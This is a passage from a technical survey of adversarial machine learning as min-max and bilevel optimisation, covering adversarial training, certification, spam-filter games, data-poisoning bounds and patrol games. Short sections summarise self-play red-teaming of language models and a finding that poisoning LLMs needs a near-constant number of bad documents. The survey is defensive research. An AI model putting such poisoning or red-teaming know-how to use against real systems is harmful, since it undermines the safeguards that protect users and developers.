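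Results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, were much better. The network correctly classified 98.8 per cent of unaltered digits and 93.2 per cent of digits altered by one run of 40 attack steps. With 100 steps and 20 restarts, the figure fell to 89.3 per cent. Training against PGD failed with very small networks, which put every digit in the same class.

### How hard min-max problems are in general

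Even with a perfect attack, the alternating procedure may cycle, as the best replies did in the home-or-clinic example. The same can happen with the second feature of the two-feature classifier. While the feature has a positive weight, the attacker lowers it from 0.3 to −0.2. A model trained afresh on such inputs would give the feature a negative weight. The attacker would then raise it from 0.3 to 0.8, and the next model would give it a positive weight again. The designer does best to ignore the feature, but alternating best replies never lead to that choice. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) proves that such alternation may fail to converge even for a simple linear classifier, although the game has an equilibrium with a robust classifier.

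More complicated losses may have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose the designer picks x and the attacker picks y, both between 0 and 1, and the loss is (x − y)². If the designer moves first, she should choose x = 1/2, which limits the loss to 1/4. The attacker then replies with 0 or 1, and the designer would want to move towards that value, so no pair of choices satisfies both.

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proves that deciding whether such a pair exists is NP-hard, even approximately. A weaker kind of pair, at which neither side can gain more than a small amount by a small move, always exists if the permitted move is small enough. But finding one is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for either problem.

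Daskalakis and colleagues also prove, without relying on any unproven assumption, that any method using only the function's values and gradients can need a number of queries that grows exponentially, for example with the number of variables. For ordinary minimisation, the number needed to find an approximate local minimum grows only in proportion to L/ε, where L measures how quickly the gradient changes and ε is now the permitted error.

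Ordinary minimisation is easier because each sufficiently small step against the gradient reduces the loss, so the process must eventually slow down. When one side lowers the loss and the other raises it, no quantity has to fall with every step, and the two sides can cycle.

The 2020 proof relied on constraints that tie the two sides' choices together. Adversarial training has no such constraints, because the weights don't affect which pixels the attacker may change. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that the problem remains PPAD-hard even when each side's options don't depend on the other's choice.

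These results concern worst-case functions, and the losses of real networks may be easier. They also concern points where neither side has reason to change its choice, whereas a designer who moves first only needs weights with a low worst-case loss. Finding such weights is also difficult, because even finding the best attack on a given ReLU network is NP-hard in general.

### Different losses and the implicit gradient

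Danskin's theorem works because the attacker maximises the same loss that the designer minimises. Suppose instead that she minimises F(θ, δ) and he minimises some other function f(θ, δ). If θ and δ are single numbers, the derivative of her loss is

dF/dθ = ∂F/∂θ + (dδ\*/dθ) · ∂F/∂δ.

The whole expression is the *implicit gradient*. Its last term accounts for the way the attack shifts with the model. To find dδ\*/dθ, the designer uses the fact that ∂f/∂δ is 0 at the attacker's best response, as long as he hasn't reached a limit. This remains true as θ changes, so the derivative of ∂f/∂δ along the way is 0 too:

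∂²f/∂θ∂δ + (∂²f/∂δ²) · dδ\*/dθ = 0,
and hence dδ\*/dθ = −(∂²f/∂θ∂δ) / (∂²f/∂δ²).

For example, let f = (δ − θ)², so the attacker always chooses δ = θ, and let F = (θ − 1)² + δ². The formula gives dδ\*/dθ = 2/2 = 1. A designer who treats the attack as fixed uses only the derivative 2(θ − 1) and settles on θ = 1, where her loss is 1. The implicit gradient is 2(θ − 1) + 2θ. It is 0 at θ = 1/2, where her loss is 1/2.

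If the attacker can't raise δ above 0.3, his best response stays at 0.3 for any θ above 0.3, so dδ\*/dθ is 0 and the extra term, (∂F/∂δ)(dδ\*/dθ), vanishes. If the two sides' aims are exactly opposite, ∂F/∂δ is 0 at any best response strictly within the attack's limits, so the extra term vanishes there too, consistent with Danskin's theorem.

With many variables, the division becomes multiplication by a matrix inverse. For a CIFAR-10 image, the matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, so calculating this product exactly for each image in each training step would be very slow.

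### FAST-BAT

FAST-AT reduces the computation needed for adversarial training by using a single attack step from a random starting point. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* that this method approximately solves a bilevel program in which the attack uses only a simplified loss, built from the sign of each pixel's gradient. A small change in the model's weights rarely flips a sign, so the attack appears not to respond to the change, and the extra gradient term for that response is 0 almost everywhere.

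Their alternative, FAST-BAT, uses the gradient itself instead of its signs. The attacker minimises a linear approximation to his objective plus a penalty, (λ/2) times the squared distance from a starting point z. His best response then has a formula:

δ\* = z − (1/λ) · (gradient of his objective at z), with each value cut off at the limits.

This response does shift with the weights. Zhang and colleagues derived the shift from the KKT conditions. Pixels whose values are at a limit contribute nothing to it, as in the small example. To avoid inverting the large matrix, they assumed that the second derivatives of the attacker's objective with respect to the pixels are 0, which is plausible for ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear. Each training step then adds a correction to the ordinary update.

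The experiments trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes through the data on one graphics card, and the results are averages over ten runs. FAST-AT-GA adds a penalty to FAST-AT to stabilise training. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, and *robust accuracy* is the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly under attack.

| Method | No attack, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | No attack, ε = 16/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 | Seconds per pass |
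|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAST-AT | 82.4 | 41.9 | 44.2 | 12.5 | 23.1 |
| FAST-AT-GA | 79.7 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 18.0 | 75.3 |
| FAST-BAT | 80.0 | 45.2 | 68.2 | 18.8 | 61.4 |

(Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 is the same limit as 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.)

FAST-BAT was more robust than the other two methods and kept much more of its ordinary accuracy at the larger limit. It took 2.7 times as long as FAST-AT but less time than FAST-AT-GA. However, these figures don't isolate the effect of the implicit gradient. FAST-BAT also takes a preliminary attack step to choose z, so part of the gain may come from a stronger attack.

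### An attacker who counts errors

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the usual attacker has the wrong objective. The attacker is meant to cause mistakes by the network, but the number of mistakes jumps as the image changes and has no useful gradient. Designers therefore make the attacker maximise the cross-entropy instead, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

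Cross-entropy can be high even when the network classifies an image correctly. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can produce one of two outcomes. In the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 and every other class 0.10 or less. In the second, it gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The cross-entropy is 2.21 in the first case and 0.71 in the second, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first, even though only the second image is misclassified. This problem doesn't arise with two classes, because lowering the probability of one raises that of the other.

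The remedy is to let the attacker maximise the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. He tries each wrong class and keeps the largest margin. If the largest possible margin is positive, he has found a mistake, and if it is negative, none exists. The designer still minimises the cross-entropy, because a low enough value guarantees a correct answer. The two sides now have different objectives, and the game is no longer zero-sum.

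Robey and colleagues call the attack BETA and the training method BETA-AT. They compared BETA-AT with ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10, using ten attack steps in both. The table gives accuracy under a separate attack, APGD, for the best and final versions of each network during training.

| Training | Best version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 44.3 | 44.1 |
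| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 45.3 | 45.3 |

BETA-AT's main advantage is that it avoids *robust overfitting*, a fall in robust accuracy on test images late in training. But training with PGD and saving the best version of the network gives almost the same robustness. BETA-AT also needs more computation, because with ten classes it runs nine attacks per image instead of one.

The change of objective made more difference to testing. On nine of the most robust networks then available, a 30-step BETA attack with a single start came within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, which used 100 steps and five restarts.

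BETA-AT does not fully solve the bilevel program either. The attacker still searches with gradients and may miss the highest margin. The published algorithm also updates the weights as if the attack were fixed, which leaves out the extra term of the implicit gradient. Danskin's theorem no longer justifies this when the attacker's and defender's objectives differ.

### Robust accuracy by 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 networks on it for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, all published between 2018 and 2024. It also counts 30 networks for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, with ε = 4/255.

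*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten of the CIFAR-10 networks and found robust accuracies from 43.21 to 70.69 per cent. It calls the highest figure state of the art, but that network dates from 2023 and the leaderboard has later entries, so the record may be higher. In 2017, the best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 45.8 per cent against 20-step PGD, which AutoAttack would probably have lowered. Robustness has improved substantially, but the 2023 network still misclassifies about three in ten images when an attacker makes changes that people hardly notice.

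### Certified bounds

All these figures depend on the attacks used to measure them. Defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks have often failed against attacks tailored to them. Critics of adversarial training therefore object that a defence is only as good as the attack it was trained on.

A designer can answer this objection with a *certificate*, a proof that no allowed change to a given input alters the network's answer. The formula for the two-feature classifier is a certificate because it gives the lowest score any attack can reach.

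The simplest certificates for a neural network are based on a range calculated for each unit. Suppose a network has two ReLU units, with inputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and its score is twice the output of the first unit minus the output of the second. The input is (1, 0), and a positive score is correct.

| Largest change to each feature | Range of each unit | Guaranteed score | True lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
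| 0.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 2 × 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 2 × 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.2 | 0.2 |

The ranges prove that no attack succeeds with changes of up to 0.1. No attack succeeds with changes of up to 0.2 either, but the ranges fail to prove it because the calculation combines the first unit's lowest value with the second unit's highest, which would require x₁ to be 0.8 and 1.2 at once. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

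Tighter methods replace each ReLU unit with linear inequalities, which turns the attacker's problem into a linear program. Any feasible solution of the program's dual gives an upper bound on what any attack can achieve. A designer can also train the network to improve this bound, which again gives her a single-level problem. The bound may overstate what an attacker can achieve, but it never understates it.

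*Randomised smoothing* works for networks of any size. It adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the network's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation 0.25 and at least 90 per cent of the noisy copies would get the same answer, no change to the image shorter than 0.32 can alter the result. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The 90 per cent is estimated from samples, so the proof holds only with high probability. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, so this certificate would not cover the attack that RobustBench uses.

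For any one network, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under an attack. The gap between those two figures is the share of images on which a stronger attack might still succeed, so if the gap is small, the designer knows roughly how robust the network is to any attack within S. Neither figure covers changes outside S, such as rotating the picture.

The close agreement between BETA and AutoAttack is weaker but still useful evidence, because the two attacks found almost the same weaknesses despite having different objectives and using different amounts of computation. A much better attack on those networks may exist, but it probably isn't a small variation on the usual gradient search.

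### Language models that attack themselves

An attacker of a language model writes prompts to make it give harmful answers. No ε limits these prompts, and even 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁹⁴ of them. Words also can't be changed by small amounts, so the small steps PGD takes in pixel values don't carry over directly.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) instead trains one model as both attacker and defender. In each round of the method, called Self-RedTeam, the model writes an attack and then responds to it. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, improves the model in both roles. Because both roles share one set of weights, the designer doesn't have to store and train a second model.

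The researchers compared the self-play attacks with those of a model trained only as an attacker, starting both from the same 1,000 prompts. The attacker-only model's attacks were varied at first but narrowed to a few patterns, such as requests to plan a disinformation campaign, while the self-play attacks stayed more diverse. Diversity matters because a defender trained against only a few patterns can learn to recognise them, as the CIFAR-10 network did with the one-step attack.

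But varied attacks are not necessarily strong. In self-play, the attacker and defender change together, so neither stays fixed while the other adapts. After release, the model is fixed, and an attacker can search for its weaknesses for as long as they like. To estimate how well the model would resist such an attacker, a tester has to freeze it and train a new attacker against it.

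## Classifiers facing strategic data, and data poisoning

A spammer wants his own messages delivered and doesn't need the filter to fail on anything else. He rewrites those messages after the filter is in place, so the learner moves first. In data poisoning, the attacker moves first, because he adds bad examples to the training data before the model is trained. The order of moves changes the mathematics and what the designer can gain from it.

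### The Stackelberg prediction game

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, modelled spam filtering as a leader-follower game. The designer picks weights w for a linear filter, which treats an email x as spam if its score wᵀx is positive. The senders, whom the model merges into one player, see w and turn each email xᵢ into x̂ᵢ. If all emails count equally, the designer's problem is to

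minimise over w the average of ℓ(wᵀx̂ᵢ, yᵢ), plus (r/2)‖w‖²,
where each x̂ᵢ minimises h(wᵀx̂ᵢ) + (ρ/2)‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖².

Here yᵢ is the correct label, ℓ is the designer's loss, and the term with r keeps the weights small. The sender's loss h rises with the score, because the filter blocks emails with high scores. Changing the text also adds to his loss, and ρ sets how much. The game is general-sum, since a fraudster's profit is not simply the email provider's loss.

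A sender gains nothing from a change that leaves the score alone, so he moves each email along w:

x̂ᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw, with τᵢ = −h′(wᵀx̂ᵢ)/ρ.

This optimality condition replaces the lower level with one unknown number and one equation per email. The replacement is exact if h is convex and smooth and the senders can reach every point in the feature space. Real emails meet the last condition only roughly, because a sender can't add a fraction of a word. As with most such reformulations, standard solvers may find only a local solution.

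If h is the score, every τᵢ equals −1/ρ and every score falls by κ = ‖w‖²/ρ. The designer can allow for this in training by requiring a score of at least 1 + κ for spam and at most −(1 − κ) for legitimate email, so that both are at least one unit from the boundary after the shift.

### The spam experiment

Brückner and Scheffer tested three versions of the game on four collections of 75,496 to 169,612 emails each. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the 4,000 oldest, then tested it on the later emails in order of arrival. They repeated the training 20 times and split each test set into 20 parts, which gave 80 comparisons for every pair of methods. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of flagged emails that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags.

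The version with a logistic loss for the senders did best among the three. The table counts only statistically significant differences.

| Rival method | Logistic version better | Rival better |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 69 | 6 |
| Logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| Game with a worst-case sender | 48 | 9 |
| Game with a linear sender loss | 23 | 10 |
| Game with simultaneous moves | 16 | 14 |

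(A support vector machine, or SVM, is a linear classifier that leaves as wide a margin as it can between the two classes. Neither it nor logistic regression allows for senders who react.)

Anticipating the senders clearly helped, and so did giving them their own aims instead of assuming the worst case. The evidence that the order of moves matters is much weaker, because the game with simultaneous moves did almost as well. The senders in these collections were reacting to the filters of their time, not to those in the experiment, so the test measures how well each model predicts how email changes over the years. On the collection that covered only about three months, most methods performed alike.

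The logistic version predicted that senders would change far more words in spam than in legitimate email. At the lowest penalty for changes, it predicted that they would add 14.6 words to the average spam message and delete 17.6, compared with 1.4 and 1.6 for a legitimate one. The penalty was the same for both, but the filter already let most legitimate emails through, so their senders had little to gain from changing them.

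*Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) drops the 2011 model's requirement that the lower level be convex with a unique best response, and reports more accurate predictions than that model on later spam and fake reviews. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) applies a gradient method to a similar spam model, using collections of up to 75,419 emails.

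### Why squared losses have an exact solution

In 2020, Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding found a version of the game that a computer can solve to global optimality in polynomial time. Both sides use squared losses. Each data provider has features x and wants the prediction to be z, while the correct value is y. A wine producer, for instance, might want a predicted quality of 6 for a wine that deserves 2. He chooses x̂ to minimise

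(wᵀx̂ − z)² + γ‖x̂ − x‖²,

where γ is the price of altering the data.

Let s = wᵀx be the prediction from honest data and p the prediction after he alters it. The cheapest way to get from s to p is again to move along w, and it costs (p − s)²/α, where α = ‖w‖²/γ. He therefore minimises (p − z)² + (p − s)²/α. The derivative of a square is linear, so setting the derivative to zero gives a linear equation with the solution

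p = (s + αz)/(1 + α).

The altered prediction is a weighted average of the honest one and the one the provider wants. The weights depend only on α, which is the same for every provider. With a logistic loss, finding each provider's reply would instead require solving a separate nonlinear equation.

Suppose the wine has a single feature, x = 2, and γ = 1. With w = 1, the honest prediction is 2, which is correct, but the producer raises it to (2 + 6)/2 = 4. With w = 1/2, the honest prediction is only 1 and α is 1/4, so the producer raises it to (1 + 1.5)/1.25 = 2, the correct value. The designer therefore chooses w = 1/2 because it predicts correctly on the data she will receive, even though it would be wrong on honest data.

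### From thirty programs to a sphere

With the formula for p in place of the lower level, the designer's problem is to

minimise ‖(αz + Xw)/(1 + α) − y‖² subject to ‖w‖² = γα,

where the rows of X are the honest data, and y and z now list the values for all providers. The fraction makes the problem nonconvex. Bishop and colleagues guessed a value for the lowest possible loss, checked whether the guess was too high or too low, and kept halving the interval. Each check was a *semidefinite program*, a convex problem in which a matrix built from the variables must have no negative eigenvalues.

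In *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that this required solving about 30 semidefinite programs in each of their tests. They made the guess a variable, which left one program of about the same size. A change of coordinates then made the matrix diagonal except for its last row and column. This let them replace the matrix condition with a list of short inequalities, giving a *second-order cone program*. The work per solver step fell from roughly n³ to n, where n is the number of features.

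The times for 1,000 examples with 2,000 features were:

| Formulation | Time |
|---|---|
| Series of semidefinite programs | 7,496 s |
| One semidefinite program | 178 s |
| Second-order cone program | 0.37 s |

The paper therefore reports a speed-up of more than 20,000 times, but this excludes the 0.41 seconds needed to compute the new coordinates. With that time included, the speed-up over the original method is about 9,700 times.

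Computing those coordinates becomes the bottleneck as the number of features grows. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, avoided the step with a different change of variables:

w̃ = 2w/(√γ(1 + α)) and α̃ = (α − 1)/(α + 1).

The constraint ‖w‖² = γα then becomes ‖w̃‖² + α̃² = 1, so the new variables lie on a sphere of radius 1. The fraction disappears as well, because

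(αz + Xw)/(1 + α) = ((1 + α̃)/2)z + (√γ/2)Xw̃,

which is linear in the new variables. What remains is an ordinary least-squares problem on a sphere. In the wine example, w = 1/2 becomes w̃ = 0.8 and α̃ = −0.6, and 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The prediction is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 = 2, as before. The point α̃ = 1 has no counterpart in the original problem, but if that problem has a solution, so does the sphere problem at some other point.

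Minimising a quadratic function on a sphere is one of the few nonconvex problems for which strong duality holds, so a solver can find the global minimum. The 2022 paper used a Lanczos method, which only multiplies the data matrix by vectors and so can skip every zero in the data. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses ADMM, which keeps two copies of the solution, one that lowers the loss and one that stays on the sphere, and gradually forces them to agree. ADMM factorises one matrix at the start and reuses the factorisation at every step.

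| Tests | Examples | Features | Non-zero entries | Cone program | Lanczos | ADMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,000 | 10,000 | all | 94.5 s | 1.6 s | – |
| 2022 | 15,000 | 30,000 | 1% | 1,539 s | 2.4 s | – |
| 2026 | 5,000 | 10,000 | all | 27.2 s | 4.9 s | 12.5 s |
| 2026 | 15,000 | 30,000 | 0.01% | 342 s | 1.3 s | 0.7 s |
| 2026 | 90,000 | 30,000 | 0.01% | 490 s | 2.8 s | 9.0 s |

The sphere was up to 637 times faster than the cone program in 2022 and up to 501 times faster in 2026. In the last two rows, the average example has only three non-zero features. On equally sparse data, ADMM was faster than Lanczos except in some of the largest tests, which had at least 25,000 features and at least as many examples. On dense data, neither method was consistently faster. The 2026 comparison may understate Lanczos's speed, because Lanczos ran about two to six times faster on dense data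 of the same sizes in the 2022 tests, despite an older computer.

On the real data sets in the 2026 tests, both methods' losses were within 0.01 per cent of the cone program's. The 2021 paper also measured prediction error, on 1,599 red wines and 52,397 blog posts. The exact methods had the lowest average error, ahead of ordinary regression. But the researchers simulated the manipulation with the same formula that is built into the predictor. Real wine producers may want other scores or face other costs, and solving the problem exactly doesn't correct for that.

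### When the attacker moves first

In *data poisoning*, the attacker changes the training data and the learner then fits a model to it. If D is the clean data and T(D) is the set of altered versions he can produce, the worst case is the solution of

maximise J(θ) over D̃ in T(D),
subject to θ minimising the training loss on D̃,

where J measures the damage, such as the number of errors on test data. The program is the attacker's, but a defender can use it too, because its maximum is the most damage that any allowed change can do.

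If the training loss is smooth and convex, the lower-level problem is equivalent to the condition that the loss has zero gradient. Suppose a learner estimates a number by minimising the sum of squared distances to 100 data points. The attacker controls three of them, the other 97 average 0, and a filter rejects anything outside the range from −10 to 10. The derivative is zero when the estimate equals the average of all 100 points. The attacker can therefore shift the estimate by at most 30/100 = 0.3, whereas without the filter the shift would have no limit.

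The optimality conditions of a support vector machine include either-or conditions, which binary variables can express. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses this to rewrite the problem of an attacker who flips training labels exactly as a mixed-integer linear program. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) does something similar for an attacker who alters features.

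Both papers extend the result to neural networks through the *neural tangent kernel*, a measure of similarity between inputs that describes how a very wide network learns. Training such a network is nearly equivalent to solving a convex problem, fitting a support vector machine with this kernel. The guarantees hold for sufficiently wide networks, but the kernel is only an approximation for a network of ordinary width.

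The training loss of an ordinary network isn't convex, so a zero gradient doesn't determine which model training will produce. The result also depends on the initial weights and the order of the data. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) fixes both and writes every training step as constraints in one large program. The solution is exact for that training run, but the program is very hard to solve.

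The experiments used only linear models. With 100 training points and nine features, the solver could prove the worst case within an hour only when fewer than six labels were flipped. There are about 75 million ways to flip five labels out of 100 and 1.2 billion ways to flip six. When the solver runs out of time, its current bound is still a valid limit on the damage, though perhaps a loose one.

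Larger networks need approximations. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates a range that must contain each weight after every training step. These ranges resemble those used to certify a finished network, and they too can become too wide to be useful. On Sosnin and colleagues' small data sets, existing methods of this kind guaranteed an accuracy of 0 per cent. A defender can also use the implicit gradient to search for damaging data, but a failed search doesn't rule out a better attack.

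Another approach avoids solving the bilevel program by changing the learner. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) trains many models on separate parts of the data and predicts the class with the most votes. Each flipped label affects only one model. If 60 of 100 models vote for one class and 40 for another, nine flipped labels can't change the result, because the vote would still be at least 51 to 49. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) brings exact certification to such ensembles.

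### Upper bounds on the damage

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) avoided the bilevel program by giving the attacker a slightly different objective. Their attacker adds εn bad examples to n clean ones. The defender discards examples outside a permitted set F and trains on the rest.

The defender cares about the loss on new data. If the training set is large enough, this is close to the loss on the clean training data, which can't exceed the loss on the clean and bad data together, because no example has a negative loss. The attacker in the modified problem maximises this combined loss, and the learner minimises it. Their aims are now exactly opposite, as in the location game. Letting the learner move first can only help the attacker, so the combined loss is at most

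(average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε · (highest loss of θ on any example in F)

for every model θ. The attacker's many choices reduce to finding one worst example. The defender then looks for the θ with the lowest total, which is a convex problem if the loss is convex. The worst examples found along the way also form an actual attack, and the damage it does shows how tight the bound is.

The tests used support vector machines and a filter that removes examples too far from the centre of their class. MNIST-1-7 contains handwritten ones and sevens, Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, and IMDB contains film reviews.

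| Data | Class centres | Bad examples per 100 clean | Error without attack | Highest error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | known | 30 | 1% | 4% |
| Dogfish | known | 30 | 1% | 4% |
| IMDB | known | 3 | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST-1-7 | estimated | 30 | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | estimated | 30 | 1% | 22% |

For the first two rows, the method also certified that no attack could raise the error above 7 per cent on MNIST-1-7 or 10 per cent on Dogfish. The film reviews were much easier to attack because the filter rules out little when the data contain 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant.

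The filter in the first three rows uses the true class centres, which no real defender has. A filter that estimates the centres from the poisoned data is much weaker, because bad examples shift the estimates. With at most five bad examples per 100, the method could still certify both image sets.

The bounds assume that the filter removes little important clean data, and computing them requires a clean data set. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using them to compare defences at the design stage. The bounds also don't hold for nonconvex losses, since an attacker might steer training towards a bad local minimum.

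The share of bad data may also be the wrong measure. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that defence becomes impossible once the bad share reaches the order of 1/k, where k is the number of examples that the most efficient learner needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (pieces of text). The number of bad documents an attacker needed hardly changed, so the share needed fell roughly 40-fold. A designer who doesn't know how many documents an attacker could insert can therefore overestimate the protection that a guarantee against a fixed share provides.

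### What the designer learns from each order

If the designer leads, she gets a predictor she can deploy that already accounts for the replies she expects. It is only as good as her estimates of what the data providers want and how hard it is for them to change their data. If the attacker leads, the designer gets a limit on the damage to a training procedure she has already chosen. She can compare procedures by their limits, as with the two filters above, but the calculation doesn't produce a new procedure.

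*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) points out that moving second is never worse in a zero-sum game. In the earlier example with the loss (x − y)², a designer who moves first loses 1/4, while one who has seen y can match it and lose nothing. A designer facing poisoned data doesn't get this advantage. She sees the data before fitting the model, but she can't tell which examples are bad, and the attacker may already know her training procedure.

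When data providers act in their own interest, the game usually isn't zero-sum, and the 2021 paper gives examples in which both sides prefer the providers to lead. The designer can influence who leads by how often she retrains. Providers adapt to a model that she rarely updates, but if she updates it faster than they change, she adapts to them. Frequent retraining on data from users also gives a poisoner more opportunities to insert bad examples, however. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the leader-follower game as a special case of *performative prediction*, the study of models that change the data they are later used on.

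## How real attackers respond and what deployed systems show

Most of the methods so far assume that the attacker sees the defender's strategy and makes the best possible reply. The attacker's mistakes can only help the defender in a zero-sum game such as the location problem, but they can hurt both sides in a general-sum game. For example, a burglar who picks the wrong house may earn less and still destroy something the owner can't replace. Patrol games are usually general-sum, so researchers have tested computed schedules on people.

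### Three pirates and eight doors

Pita et al. (2010), in *Robust Solutions to Stackelberg Games*, turned the patrol problem at Los Angeles airport into a treasure hunt. Three pirates guard eight doors, one for each terminal. The player opens one door and gets a reward, or a penalty if a pirate is there. Across all the experiments, 218 people played 2,960 games. In the main experiments, engineering students started with $8 and won or lost 15 cents per point.

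The researchers used four payoff tables and varied what the players could observe. Some saw nothing before choosing, some watched the pirates for 5 or 20 rounds, and some learned the exact probability of a pirate at each door. Forty players faced each combination of schedule, payoff table and observation.

One schedule came from DOBSS, which assumes a perfect attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour. Another, called maximin, makes the defender's payoff at her worst door as high as possible. The paper's own method, COBRA, allows for two human weaknesses. It assumes that the attacker may open any door that seems within 2.5 points of the best, and it plans for the one that hurts the defender most. It also assumes that his estimate of each door's protection lies between the true probability x and an even spread of the three pirates:

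x′ = α · 3/8 + (1 − α) · x.

For example, with α = 0.5, a door that has a pirate 70 per cent of the time seems to have one 54 per cent of the time.

In one payoff table, the defender averaged −2.19 points under DOBSS and −0.33 under COBRA with α = 0.37 against players who knew the exact probabilities. Only one in eight players chose a door that gave the defender as much as DOBSS had predicted. But in another table, DOBSS did significantly better than every other schedule. COBRA overtook it there only after the researchers changed α and recruited 40 new players, scoring −1.35 to DOBSS's −1.5. In the zero-sum table, DOBSS and maximin give the same schedule, and no other schedule did better against fully informed players.

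Players who had observed nothing behaved as if every door had the same protection, and α = 1 did best in all four tables. In one, raising α from 0 to 1 improved the defender's average from −1.46 to 0.7. She gains by concentrating her guards on the doors that look best to someone who knows only the payoffs. This schedule is close to deterministic, so it is dangerous if the attacker has been watching. High values of α did badly against informed players. A police force rarely knows how long an attacker has watched. *A Robust Approach for Modeling Limited Observability in Bilevel Optimization* extends this concern to bilevel programs in general.

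### Eight gates that were equally good

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, ran a similar game with three guards and eight gates on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They combined seven payoff tables with ten schedules to make 70 games, and at least 80 people played each one. Players saw the exact probabilities and earned 50 cents plus one cent a point.

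On average, 67 per cent of the players did not choose the gate with the highest expected payoff. One of the games suggests that this was often not poor reasoning. In that game, DOBSS's schedule made each of the eight gates worth between 1.6 and 1.7 points to a player, so the worst choice cost about a tenth of a cent. The choice mattered much more to the defender. DOBSS relied on an attack on gate 6, where she could expect 2.7 points, but 36 per cent of the players chose gate 8, where she could expect −4.0. Gate 8 had a reward of only 2 points, but it was guarded just 7 per cent of the time.

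A perfectly rational attacker could have chosen gate 8 too. The mistake was mainly to assume that an attacker who is indifferent between gates will choose the one the defender prefers. The defender could give a rational attacker a small reason to prefer gate 6, but people may not notice it.

The table compares four schedules for this game, using the probabilities and choices that Yang and colleagues published. The middle column is the defender's average payoff against the players. The other two columns give her expected payoff against an attacker who maximises his own payoff and against one who picks the gate that is worst for her.

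| Schedule | Perfect attacker | Players | Worst gate for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOBSS | 2.7 | −1.6 | −4.0 |
| COBRA | 0.8 | −0.4 | −3.5 |
| Quantal response | 0.7 | 0.2 | −2.5 |
| Maximin | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

### From one best reply to a probability for every target

The third schedule in the table comes from *quantal response*, a model in which people make small mistakes often and expensive mistakes rarely. If target i is worth Uᵢ to the attacker, he attacks it with probability

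qᵢ = exp(λUᵢ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ),

where the sum runs over all targets. The number λ measures how reliably he picks the better target. Suppose three houses are worth 3, 2 and 0 points to a burglar.

| λ | House worth 3 | House worth 2 | House worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.76 | 63.7% | 29.8% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | almost 0 |

At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows his behaviour approaches the best response. The value of λ depends on the unit of payoff. If the same prizes were worth twice as many points, half the λ would describe the same behaviour.

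The defender can use this formula in place of the lower level of the bilevel program. She no longer needs optimality conditions or a rule for ties, because each of her strategies determines the probability of attack on each target. The drawback is that her objective becomes a ratio of sums of exponentials, which can have several local maxima.

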